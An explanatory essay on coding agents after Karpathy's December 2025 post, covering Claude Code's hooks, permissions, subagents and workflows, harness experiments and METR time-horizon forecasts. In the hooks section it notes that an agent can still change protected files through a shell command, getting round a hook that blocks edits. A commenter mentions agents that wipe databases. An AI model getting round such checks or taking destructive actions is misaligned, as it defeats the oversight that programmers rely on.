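The largest change since Karpathy's post is auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. It began as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and by November 2026 terminal sessions started in it by default. Auto mode spares the programmer many interruptions, but it relies on a second model that can also make mistakes.

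Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set points, such as before or after a tool runs, or when the agent finishes. The model does not choose whether they run. A hook can reformat every edited file or block an edit. Anthropic describes a written instruction such as "never edit this file" as "a request, not a guarantee", whereas a hook that blocks the edit enforces the rule.

A hook can enforce rules only on the actions it checks. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives a script that stops the editing tools from changing files on a protected list, but warns that the agent can still change those files with a shell command. Permission rules can block some of these commands. For firmer protection, programmers need a sandbox, which restricts the files that any command can write to.

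Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a programmer can undo a bad change. Claude Code cannot undo actions on other systems, such as deleting records from a live database, so permissions matter most for these actions.

### How work is divided

A subagent runs its own loop with a separate context. The main agent might have one read fifty files to find where the program calculates tax. The files go into the subagent's context, and only its final answer goes into the main agent's. This saves space in the main context, but if the subagent leaves out a detail, the main agent may never receive it.

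A slash command, such as `/code-review`, starts a saved procedure when the programmer types it. Slash commands were separate from skills when Karpathy wrote his post. *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Anthropic has since merged custom commands into skills, so one file can serve as both a command for the programmer and instructions that the model loads when relevant.

"Workflows" has also gained a narrower meaning. In December 2025 it could refer to any routine for working with agents. In late May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a short program that starts dozens or hundreds of subagents. With ordinary subagents, the main model decides at each turn what to do next, whereas in a workflow the program controls the steps and keeps intermediate results out of the main context. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes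 an audit that assigns one agent to each file and has other agents try to refute the findings. Such runs use many more tokens than an ordinary session.

IDE integrations bring the agent into the programmer's editor, where it runs the same loop. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* lists extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains editors. In VS Code, the extension shows proposed changes beside the code and lets the programmer review a plan before the agent carries it out.

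By late 2026, Karpathy's list had become easier to start learning because Claude Code could do some of the work he thought programmers had to master. It could write a hook from a description in English, and its `/doctor` command could find unused skills and suggest cuts to an overlong memory file. But there was also more to learn, because Anthropic had added features, including messages between sessions and "mods" that change the program's interface.

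### A memory leak from request to pull request

The tools could work together to track down a memory leak, the kind of bug involved in Cherny's reply to Karpathy. A program with a memory leak keeps data it no longer needs, so its memory use climbs until it slows down or crashes. Suppose an online shop's server has crashed every night since Tuesday's release. The project already has a memory file with the test commands, a hook that formats edited files, and an MCP connection to the service that records the server's memory use. A permission rule makes the agent ask before it publishes code.

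The programmer opens Claude Code in the editor, selects plan mode, describes the crashes, and asks for the cause, a fix and a pull request. The harness adds this prompt, the memory file and the tool descriptions to the context. The model uses the MCP connection to fetch a chart that shows memory use climbing steadily from the hour of the release. The release changed 60 files, so the model has a subagent read them, and the subagent returns a paragraph identifying three suspicious changes.

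The model proposes to reproduce the leak and then test each suspect. Once the programmer approves the plan, the model starts a copy of the server, requests 10,000 product pages and compares the contents of memory before and after. The program has kept 10,000 "listeners", small functions that wait for a price to change. The model uses the language server to find every place where the code creates a listener, and finds one where the code never removes it.

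The model writes a test that fails if any listeners remain after a page closes, then changes the code. The hook formats the file. The language server reports a type error in the new code, and the model corrects it. The new test passes, but an older test fails because the change removes the listener before the customer has finished paying. The model moves the removal later, and both tests pass.

The programmer types `/code-review`. The review finds that a listener remains when a page ends in an error, so the model handles that case too. When the model tries to publish the code, the permission rule makes the harness pause for the programmer's approval. The programmer reads the 14 changed lines and the tests, and allows it. A colleague reviews the pull request and asks whether the mobile app depends on the old behaviour. The programmer confirms that it doesn't, and the colleague approves the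 pull request.

The language server, the older test and the automated review each caught a fault that the other two missed. The colleague's question was about a program outside the project, which the agent had no reason to open.

### Why combining the parts could matter

Suppose that a job takes *n* steps, that each step goes wrong with probability *q*, and that a check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then

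(1 − *q*(1 − *c*))^*n*

A 20-step job succeeds about 67% of the time if each step is 98% reliable and there is no check. If a check catches and repairs four errors in five, the success rate rises to about 92%. Without a check, the model would need to be 99.6% reliable at each step to match that rate.

A check usually needs several parts of the harness. For a test to catch an error, somebody must have written the test, the context must contain the command that runs it, the permissions must allow the command, and the output must return to the model. If one of these is missing, *c* falls to zero for that check and the success rate returns to 67%. A programmer who has set up three of the four may see no benefit until the last is fixed, and then a large one. This is the strongest argument for Karpathy's view that the gain came from stringing the tools together.

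It also shows how a moderate gain in reliability could have a larger effect on a person's time. Out of 100 jobs, the number that need rescuing falls from about 33 to about 8. If rescues were the programmer's only work, one person could supervise about four times as many jobs. But the programmer must also review the successful jobs, since nobody knows in advance which ones have failed.

The formula assumes that one mistake makes another no more or less likely, and that the check is equally good at catching all of them. But real errors share causes. If the model misunderstands the request, it may write the wrong code and then a test that confirms the wrong behaviour. If this happens in one job in ten and no check catches it, the success rate with checks is about 83% rather than 92%. A reviewer with a fresh context can help because it has not read the earlier reasoning, but if it is the same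 model, it may still make the same mistake.

METR's results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that failures are not independent. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 50% time horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, and although that figure is uncertain, the large gap suggests that the model fails some tasks regardless of their length. Better checks of individual steps would do little for those tasks.

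### Experiments that change only the harness

If a better harness could produce large gains, changing the harness while keeping the same model should reveal them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agentic Harness Engineering* with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their starting harness had one tool, for running shell commands, and no skills or subagents. One copy of the model attempted Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks to complete from a terminal. A second copy studied the attempts and explained the failures. A third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round tested those predictions so that the system could reverse edits that had not worked. The researchers ran ten rounds in about 32 hours and compared the best result with harnesses that people had designed.

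| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Terminus-2 | 62.9% | 40.0% |
| Starting harness, shell tool only | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Codex | 71.9% | 56.7% |
| Best harness after ten rounds | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The edits raised the success rate by 7.3 points, which removed about a quarter of the failures. But the harness with only a shell tool had already come within 2.2 points of Codex and beaten the other two designs, so much of what Karpathy listed was evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

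The 7.3 points probably overstate the gain, because Lin and colleagues chose the best of ten rounds by its score on the same 89 tasks. The finished harness also raised scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points with three other model families, which the researchers took as a sign that the edits captured general engineering experience. But those trials used the same tasks, so the edits may have suited those tasks in particular. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were new to the harness, success rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

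Lin and colleagues added the parts to the starting harness one at a time to find out which edits mattered. New tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that manages the context, runs commands and recovers from errors) each improved the results, but the rewritten system prompt by itself made them worse. This fits Anthropic's distinction between requests and enforcement, since most of the gain came from changing what the harness did rather than from better instructions.

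However, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would suggest. On the hard tasks, adding only the memory beat Codex, but the full combination did not. Lin and colleagues attribute this to interference between the components. According to the argument about checks, the parts should help more together than separately, but here they partly duplicated or obstructed one another.

Other experiments compared existing harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of harness changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses, Pi, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference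 in success, of 1.7 points. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

OpenCode did far worse than Codex in the experiment by Lin and colleagues but about as well as its rivals on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Time limits may partly explain the difference. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode typically failed by idling until time ran out, and Lin and colleagues counted a timeout as a failure. The difference may also arise because a good harness compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing the harness substantially altered success rates, and Lin and colleagues found their largest gains with models that had more room to improve.

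*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that, for all three models, an agent's odds of success roughly doubled when it ran a test after its last edit. Doubled odds would turn a 50% chance into about 67%. Some of this may be because easier problems are also easier to test. Still, a programmer can set a hook to run the final test whenever the agent finishes, instead of relying on the model to run it.

The experiments give Karpathy's claim limited support. Changing the harness made agents somewhat more successful and sometimes far cheaper to run. But a harness that raises success from 70% to 77% finishes only a tenth more jobs, so a tenfold gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as running many agents at once or needing much less of the programmer's attention. The experiments measured neither of these. They also used self-contained tasks, so they did not test what a programmer gains from a memory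 file of facts about one company's code or from a connection to its live systems.

### How a model differs from a compiler

Karpathy called the models "stochastic, fallible, unintelligible and changing", and a compiler differs from them in all four respects.

A model is stochastic because it assigns a probability to each possible next token and software normally picks one partly at random. Even when a programmer can turn the randomness off, a slightly different wording of the request may lead to a different program. One success is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is good, and a programmer who changes a skill and sees the next job succeed may have been lucky. Lin and colleagues ran every task at least twice for this reason.

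Compilers also make mistakes, but a programming language has rules that determine what each valid program means, and a compiler normally stops with an error when the source code breaks them. Requests in English have no such rules, so "Remove inactive customers" might mean hiding their accounts or deleting their purchase history. A model can implement one meaning without mentioning the other, and the code can still run with no errors.

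"Unintelligible" describes the model, but programmers can understand much of the harness. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool, and programmers can read every message the harness sent to the model and every command it ran. A model can explain why it chose one repair over another, but that explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model made the choice.

Compilers also change, but their makers try hard to keep old programs working, while the makers of models give no comparable assurance for old prompts. An instruction that fixed a problem with one model may be useless or harmful with the next. By late 2026, Claude Code had a command that searches a programmer's memory files and skills for outdated or conflicting instructions.

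The phrase "layer of abstraction" is therefore only partly right. The harness is a new programmable layer, in which programmers can write hooks, permission rules and workflow scripts, keep them with the project and expect them to run as written. But an abstraction also lets people ignore the details beneath it. Most programmers never read the machine code that a compiler produces, whereas the programmer in the memory-leak example had good reason to read all 14 lines. Anthropic advises users to think of using Claude Code as delegating to a capable colleague, which better describes how programmers work with the model. Karpathy partly concedes this when he writes that programmers must master the new layer "in addition to the usual layers below". They can stop reading the code only where their tests and other checks cover everything they care about, and few projects have checks that thorough.

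## How people responded in December 2025 and January 2026

### The exchange with Cherny

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Karpathy that he felt the same way "most weeks". The LessWrong essay *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reprints the reply, which describes how Cherny and a colleague each tried to find the cause of a memory leak in Claude Code. Cherny ran a profiler, a tool that records how a program uses memory, while using the app, then paused it and began looking through the recorded allocations by hand. The colleague asked Claude to save the contents of the program's memory to a file and search it for objects the program should have discarded. Claude found the fault on the first attempt and opened a pull request.

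The colleague needed very little of what Karpathy had listed to make the request. The colleague did have to know two older things, that a program can save its memory to a file and what a leak looks like in that file. Cherny presumably knew them too, but he hadn't thought of giving the job to Claude. He wrote that he sometimes has to remind himself that Claude can probably do a task.

Cherny concluded that newer colleagues, even recent graduates, use the models most effectively because they have no assumptions left over from weaker ones, while people who have used the tools for longer have to readjust every month or two. If he is right, this counts against Karpathy's advice to hurry, since someone who starts later has less to unlearn. But he was giving his impression of colleagues at the company that makes the model. By contrast, a programmer on the forum Hacker News would not let junior or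 even mid-level colleagues use an agent, arguing that it takes a feel for architecture to avoid an unmaintainable mess. Both could be right if newcomers are better at guessing what a model can do but worse at judging its work.

Cherny soon followed his estimate of 200 pull requests with fuller figures. He reported landing 259 in thirty days, or between eight and nine a day, containing 497 commits (saved sets of changes). They added about 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and Claude Code running Opus 4.5 had written every line. The average pull request added about 154 lines and removed 147, but another Anthropic employee indicated that many were bug fixes of a few lines.

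The program grew by only about 2,000 lines in the month. One Hacker News commenter wondered how much of the new code replaced what Claude had written in earlier pull requests. Another compared the figures to recompiling a program, which deletes 500,000 lines of machine code and creates 503,000, but which nobody calls work. The comparison is a little unfair, because replacing bad code with good code is work, but line counts can't show whether the new code was better.

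The figures also lack a baseline, since Cherny did not give his totals for a month without the agent. He left out the hours he spent planning and reviewing and the number of changes that later needed repair. Code with Andrea (2026), a monthly newsletter for app developers, summarised a thread in which he described running five Claude sessions on his own machine and another five to ten on Anthropic's website, and abandoning 10 to 20% of them. A count of finished pull requests does not include any time or money spent on the abandoned sessions.

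His routine was also simpler than Karpathy's list suggests. He began in plan mode, revised the plan until it was good, and then let Claude edit without asking permission. His team recorded Claude's mistakes in a memory file, and a hook formatted the code. His most important tip was to give Claude a way to verify its work. If the tool's creator could work mostly with these few practices, other programmers may not need to master all sixteen items on the list either.

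Cherny had an obvious commercial interest, as the LessWrong essay points out in a footnote. Hacker News commenters also noticed that Cherny had announced on 24 December, two days before Karpathy's post, that he would be more active on X because so many conversations about AI and coding were happening there. The story remained useful to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, reported that Cherny had not written code by hand for eight months. Counting back from June 2026 gives October 2025, a month before Opus 4.5 came out. The figures may still be accurate, but they describe one expert's month, and he chose what to count and had a reason to publish them.

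Karpathy was less enthusiastic in his reply to Cherny, the one about the device that mostly shoots pellets and occasionally emits a laser beam. Cherny had trouble remembering to use a tool that would probably have worked, while Karpathy could not predict when it would work so well.

Occasional spectacular results raise a programmer's average speed less than they seem to at the time. Suppose ten jobs would each take ten hours by hand. The agent does one of them spectacularly well, so it takes one hour, and saves a fifth of the time on each of the other nine. The total falls from 100 hours to 73, which makes the programmer about 1.4 times as fast. Even with five spectacular results out of ten, the programmer would be only about 2.2 times as fast. Becoming ten times as fast overall would require a spectacular result on practically every job.

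### Start now or let the tools settle

Some readers took Karpathy's closing line as sound advice. One argued on Hacker News that people who had got bad results from agents should keep trying, since each new model might be the one that works for them, and that those already getting good results had to keep changing their habits, because what used to work was no longer the best way. The newsletter Code with Andrea recommended starting more gently, by trying an agent on a side project, giving it success criteria instead of step-by-step instructions, and reviewing everything it produces. Its writer was moving his business from programming tutorials to agentic coding at the time, so he stood to gain if readers agreed.

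One commenter argued for waiting by comparing AI tools with the web. Someone in the 1990s might have warned that anyone who did not master the web immediately would be behind forever, yet twenty years later people who had not been born then were building web applications. By this argument, a programmer can let others try everything, then learn the tools that last. Another commenter had done roughly that, starting with agents only a few months before. This commenter found the tools too messy to be worth untangling earlier in 2025 but fairly simple by December.

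Another commenter had a good reply to this. Latecomers to the web did well because demand for programmers kept growing, which left room for people who were merely good enough. If models take over the work of those programmers, a latecomer may find no job left in which to catch up. A middle-aged engineer in the same thread compared the moment to the last helicopter out of Saigon and doubted that software would pay as well over the next decade as it had over the last two. When to learn the tools then depends on future employment, which nobody could predict with confidence in December 2025. But the reply also weakens the advice to hurry, because a programmer who masters the tools may still lose their job if the profession shrinks.

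People who preferred to wait could point to Anthropic's decision in January to stop subscribers from using their Claude accounts in other companies' harnesses. OpenCode and similar tools stopped working with those accounts overnight. According to Code with Andrea, Anthropic objected that the tools had been imitating Claude Code and making support impossible. Anyone who had spent the holidays perfecting such a setup had to pay much higher prices for the model or switch to something else. The habit of writing clear requests and good tests would still have been useful after a switch, but the settings might not have been.

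The same newsletter offered a video by the programming teacher Maximilian Schwarzmüller, whose message was "Relax", as a counterpoint to Karpathy. The newsletter's author thought the truth lay somewhere between their views.

Manrubia, a programmer at the software company 37signals, agreed that programming was in upheaval but rejected the idea of being behind. He reasoned that if the tools had made everyone start over, nobody was ahead. His best evidence was that skills that used to distinguish experienced programmers had suddenly lost value. *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a well-known handbook, had advised readers to know their editor. Manrubia had learned the shortcuts and search patterns that make manual editing fast, but describing a change in English was now usually quicker.

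But the rest of Manrubia's post suggests that programmers don't all start from the same place. He had used Claude Code for much of 2025 and had quickly learned how much prompts, memory and feedback loops matter. He would let an agent write a rough first version, then direct it closely until the names, methods and structure were as he wanted them. This took design judgement built up over years, and he thought clear boundaries and tight code help models as well as people. An experienced software designer who begins using agents therefore starts well ahead of a novice. Manrubia also felt that he was using only a fraction of what the tools could do, so his post answers the worry about being behind other people but not Karpathy's worry about being behind the tools.

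### Small projects and large codebases

Some people dismissed the post as hype. One commenter cited OpenAI's $2 billion in sales and marketing expenses for the first half of 2025 as a sign that the industry was buying the impression of progress. Advertising may explain why people try a tool, but it is a poor explanation of why Karpathy, who had no coding tool to sell, reversed a judgement he had made in public two months earlier.

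One commenter objected, more persuasively, that Karpathy is a machine-learning researcher for whom programming is a supporting skill, and that vibe coding seemed believable to him because his hobby projects never got very complicated. Another added that a hundred tiny projects don't amount to developing and maintaining one large codebase. All the relevant code in a small program fits in the model's context at once, and the author can throw the program away if it goes wrong. Much of the difficulty of working on a large program comes from old decisions that nobody wrote down and from customers who depend on odd behaviour.

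Others defended him. One recommended his teaching videos partly for the quality of the Python. Another complained that critics of AI had celebrated Karpathy in October, when he found agents unhelpful on nanochat, and stopped treating him as an expert once he changed his mind. Someone who checks usernames in such cases replied that the people celebrating and the people dismissing are usually different, so there was no hypocrisy.

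Cherny's report partly answers the point about size, since Claude Code is a commercial product that a team maintains. But it is a favourable case, because that team knows the tool intimately and can change the harness when it causes problems. A bank with thirty years of code has neither advantage. Karpathy's post was about the whole profession, and his own projects could support only part of what it said.

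One commenter, who was changing careers, objected to Karpathy's list. They said the industry had taken a text generator that confidently states falsehoods and sometimes wipes databases, and had responded to these flaws by adding subagents, memories and permissions. Programmers, they said, now had to understand many half-reliable assistants as well as their own system.

One commenter pointed out in reply that models can also reduce the number of layers. Programmers often add a large library, such as Moment.js for handling dates, because writing and testing the one function they need would take more than an hour. If a model can do that in minutes, the project may not need the library. The next commenter objected that libraries contain the solutions to hundreds of odd cases. Developers of a home-made replacement for React, which keeps web pages in step with their data, would have to handle those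 cases one at a time, and the code might grow until the model could no longer maintain it. So using a model instead of a library probably saves work for a date conversion, but that is doubtful for anything on the scale of React.

### When the agents failed

Many programmers could not reproduce what Cherny described. One Opus user could not understand how anybody went a month without an editor. That person had written detailed acceptance criteria, repeated the same constraints and spent about $200 in one day on code that now needed rewriting by hand. Another had let Claude Code write most of several programs in Go, F#, C and Python, and had ended up tearing each one apart. Only some web-page code was workable.

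Karpathy had called his own shortfall a skill issue, and people quickly said the same of others. Somebody who did not know how to code, but had been building complex software with agents for seven months, said the limits lay with users who did not understand the tools. Sceptics said that people who reported huge gains were not good engineers, so they could not see what was wrong with their code. Each side could so dismiss any example the other gave. One frustrated commenter also noticed that people would claim models could work like a senior engineer and then, when challenged, claim only that the models were better than last year's.

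Two stories had enough detail to be informative. One programmer could not get any model to write complicated SQL queries, even with a description of the whole database in the context. Another wrote a lot of SQL and had not had this problem for months. The second programmer's company kept its data in clear layers with meaningful names and documentation. The programmer had also built a searchable map of the data and connected it to Claude through MCP, so the model could look up the few tables it needed. This is a fairly good example of the gain Karpathy thought he was missing, because the same kind of model became useful once it had the right context. But organising the data was, in the second programmer's words, "a ton of work", and calling that a skill issue understates the effort.

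The other story comes from the comments under *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*. A programmer wanted an app to resume a session after losing its connection. If the server was in the middle of a task, it had to finish the task before sending the app an update. In plan mode, Claude kept proposing to send the update immediately, which would have missed the result. The programmer suggested putting the update in the server's queue behind the current task. Claude wrote the correct change into the plan but left out the line that added the update to the queue. When a test caught the omission, Claude changed the code to send an update after every task, which also departed from the plan. It fixed the code correctly only after the programmer told it to reread the plan.

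The test worked, but no test could have supplied the idea of using the queue. Better hooks or memory files might have prevented the forgotten line, but they probably would not have produced the design. So for this job at least, part of the shortfall came from the model.

Some people were unhappy for reasons unrelated to whether the agents worked. On 2 January, Willison (2026) published a remark by Ben Werdmuller predicting a split between programmers who want to get a product in front of users and those who find meaning in the engineering. The middle-aged engineer who thought of Saigon was, by the same account, far faster with AI, but compared the change to leaving fine furniture-making for a job in an IKEA factory. Another commenter promised to keep programming in the evenings for pleasure, on a Commodore 64 if necessary.

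### Engineers who went further in January

Several well-known engineers reported using agents more heavily than Karpathy did. Peter Steinberger, an iOS developer who founded PSPDFKit, no longer read the code his agents wrote. Code with Andrea reports that he ran three to eight projects at once and committed directly to the main branch, without pull requests. He thought the speed of the models and his own hard thinking now limited his output.

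Steve Yegge released Gas Town, a system for running 20 to 30 copies of Claude Code in parallel. It gives the agents seven roles and tracks their work in the project's version history. Heavy sessions could cost $100 to $200 an hour at Anthropic's standard prices. Yegge also described eight stages of AI-assisted programming, from little or no AI to building one's own system for managing agents. The scale is useful for describing how people work, but it ranks them by how much they automate, which doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of what they produce.

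Geoffrey Huntley used a much simpler technique, called Ralph Wiggum, in which a one-line program gives Claude the same instructions over and over. Each round starts with an empty context, and the agent learns what earlier rounds did from progress files and the project's history. A team at a hackathon used it to make over 1,100 commits across six projects in one night, for about $800. Those commits were probably worth less than the same number made by people, and the newsletter does not report what happened to the projects.

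These accounts support Karpathy's sense that much more was possible than most programmers were doing. They differ on what a programmer should learn, since Yegge built an elaborate system and Huntley a single loop. Steinberger's practice also depended on working alone, because someone who answers only to himself can accept risks that a team with paying customers can't. The newsletter said that other programmers still insisted on human review.

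### The coding overhang

*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* gave the optimistic reading of the post its name. It borrowed "overhang" from Andy Jones, who asked in July 2020, shortly after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, whether the world was in an "AI overhang". Jones argued that companies could already afford models many orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3, and might get much more capable ones just by spending the money. The 2025 essay made a similar claim about coding agents, except that the unused resource was users' skill rather than money.

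People could know more about the 2020 overhang at the time than about the one in December 2025. Large companies' training budgets were no secret in 2020, so people could see that there was room to spend more, even if they couldn't see what the results would be. In December 2025 nobody had measured how much better a perfectly skilled user would do. The essay took its tenfold figure from Karpathy and its supporting example from Cherny, so it named their impression but added no independent evidence for it.

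The essay then concluded that employees of AI companies were using coding agents to build better coding agents, which would speed up the work of building the next ones. It asked in what circumstances "superhuman coders" would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. One commenter replied that improving an agent's harness does not improve the model inside it, and that the models would still need to handle long tasks in complicated codebases. Another thought a model would still need to learn continuously or hold an entire codebase in its context, and also to operate all the other software that programmers use.

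Several people argued about the word "superhuman". One reasoned that if Cherny got more done by leaving the coding to Claude, then Claude was the better coder. Another responded by asking about the automated editing commands in an IDE, which can rename something in a thousand places faster than any person, though few people would call the IDE the better programmer. A person and a model might together outperform any person working alone, even though the model by itself does not. That would be enough for Karpathy's claim, which was about his own power with the tools.

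One supporter of the overhang argument compared the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 with that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and called the older model barely usable. This somewhat weakens the argument, because if agents were barely usable in February, users can hardly have been wasting a tenfold gain all year.

### A month of work by 2028

The essay's question about superhuman coders led to a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that they would fail to arrive in 2026 if METR's time horizons simply kept growing at about their 2025 pace. The essay's writer worked through the numbers and agreed. If a horizon of *h*₀ doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

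h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

The forecast used a doubling time of five months, an updated estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and aimed for tasks that would take a person a month, a milestone from *AI 2027*. At 50% reliability, it started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Five doublings bring that to 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, and take 25 months, from December 2025 to January 2028.

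At 80% reliability the starting point was much lower, at METR's estimated horizon of 27 minutes. The forecast assumed eight doublings over 40 months, which gave a date of April 2029.

| Doublings | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 2025 | 5 hours | 27 minutes |
| 3 | March 2027 | 40 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 5 | January 2028 | 160 hours | 14.4 hours |
| 8 | April 2029 | 1,280 hours | 115 hours |

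Eight doublings from 27 minutes give 115 hours, just under three working weeks. Reaching a full working month would take about eight and a half doublings and move the date to June 2029. The calculation is rough, and the choice of doubling time affects it far more than this correction does. The 50% date would fall in August 2027 at four months per doubling and in April 2029 at eight.

Commenters disagreed about which pace to use. One saw two trends during 2025, and thought the earlier one led to superhuman coders by 2028 and the later one to superhuman coders by 2030 or a halt in progress. Another objected to judging trends by eye and had a model write a standard statistical test for breaks in a trend. The test found one break, at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five. The p-value was about 0.03, meaning a break at least that strong would appear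 about 3% of the time if the trend had never changed. This modestly supports the five-month figure but doesn't show how long that pace would last.

A month-long horizon would not have settled the argument about superhuman coders, because Kokotajlo's model, according to the essay's writer, also required the AI to be 30 times cheaper and faster than a person. The forecast is about what new models will do, so it has no bearing on the overhang, which concerns what users could get from models that already exist.

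### What METR had measured by late 2026

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, while the formula gives about seven. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the Opus 4.6 estimate made that forecast look much too conservative by early March. However, the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally.

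The tasks were becoming too easy for the models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is long but not how long.

METR therefore added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, horizons have doubled three times since Opus 4.5. The forecast had put the third doubling in March 2027, so it came about four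 months early. Two more doublings would bring the models to a month of work in mid-2027 at the current pace, or in September 2027 at the forecast's slower pace, both before January 2028.

The five-hour and 40-hour figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different collections of tasks. Most of the human times in the new collection are also estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in the January 2026 collection. The model's score therefore depends partly on a guess about how long a week-long task would take a person.

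In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a five-month doubling time, that could shift the January 2028 date by six months in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

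Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes far more progress. The 80% forecast began at 27 minutes, near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, where small changes in a model's ability cause large changes in its measured horizon. The 50% forecast began well above that range, so it is more reliable.

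A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is also an average, and its chances vary from task to task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length. It always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who learns which jobs fall into which group can do much better than 50% by choosing what to delegate. METR's average does not include this choice, which is a skill in Karpathy's sense.

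The largest doubts concern ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with records of AI's performance on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary of the analysis, the real-world horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

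Some of that gap may come from how the tasks were timed and scored. METR times people who are new to a project. An employee who knows the code can do the same job faster, so it counts as a shorter task. Naam also responds to critics who suspect that some of the real tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success. These explanations could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

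METR had begun to test less tidy work too. It asked models to design an evaluation that its researchers could use, and had its staff grade the results. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

Its warning about longer horizons applies to the forecast of a month. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. By the same reasoning, Cherny's 259 pull requests in thirty days were a month of output but not a month-long task. METR calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, because all its tasks are self-contained and most jobs that take people months require them to work with others. A model could reach 160 hours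 on the chart and still need someone to find out what the customer wants, or to ask whether the mobile app depends on the old behaviour.

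## Karpathy's own later accounts, January to December 2026

Karpathy kept describing his work publicly during 2026, so readers can compare the December 2025 post with what he did next. He was candid and often specific about individual tasks, but he gave few measurements, and some of his accounts are inconsistent with each other.

### January: notes on coding with Claude

On 26 January, after several weeks of heavy coding with Claude, Karpathy posted long notes on X. In November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December the split was "80% agent coding and 20% edits+touchups", as quoted in *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes*. In *LLM Coding Notes*, Karpathy (2026) called this the biggest change to his way of working in about 20 years of programming. He was now programming mostly in English, which hurt his ego a bit.

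He didn't explain whether the percentages, which are round numbers, referred to time, lines or tasks. They support the December post's claim that programmers write less of the code directly, at least in his own case. By 26 December, agents were already doing most of his coding or were about to. He was using the tools heavily when he wrote that he felt behind, so the tenfold gain he had in mind would have had to come mostly from using agents better.

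In January he did not report finding that gain. He felt much faster at work he would have done anyway, but he wasn't sure how to measure the speedup, and he thought the main effect was that he did more. According to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a close paraphrase of the notes, he could write programs that had not been worth the trouble before and work on code he previously didn't know enough to work on. One reader agreed in the Hacker News thread that bigwheels (2026) started, and listed custom tools, experiments with different designs and complete test coverage among the things there was now time for.

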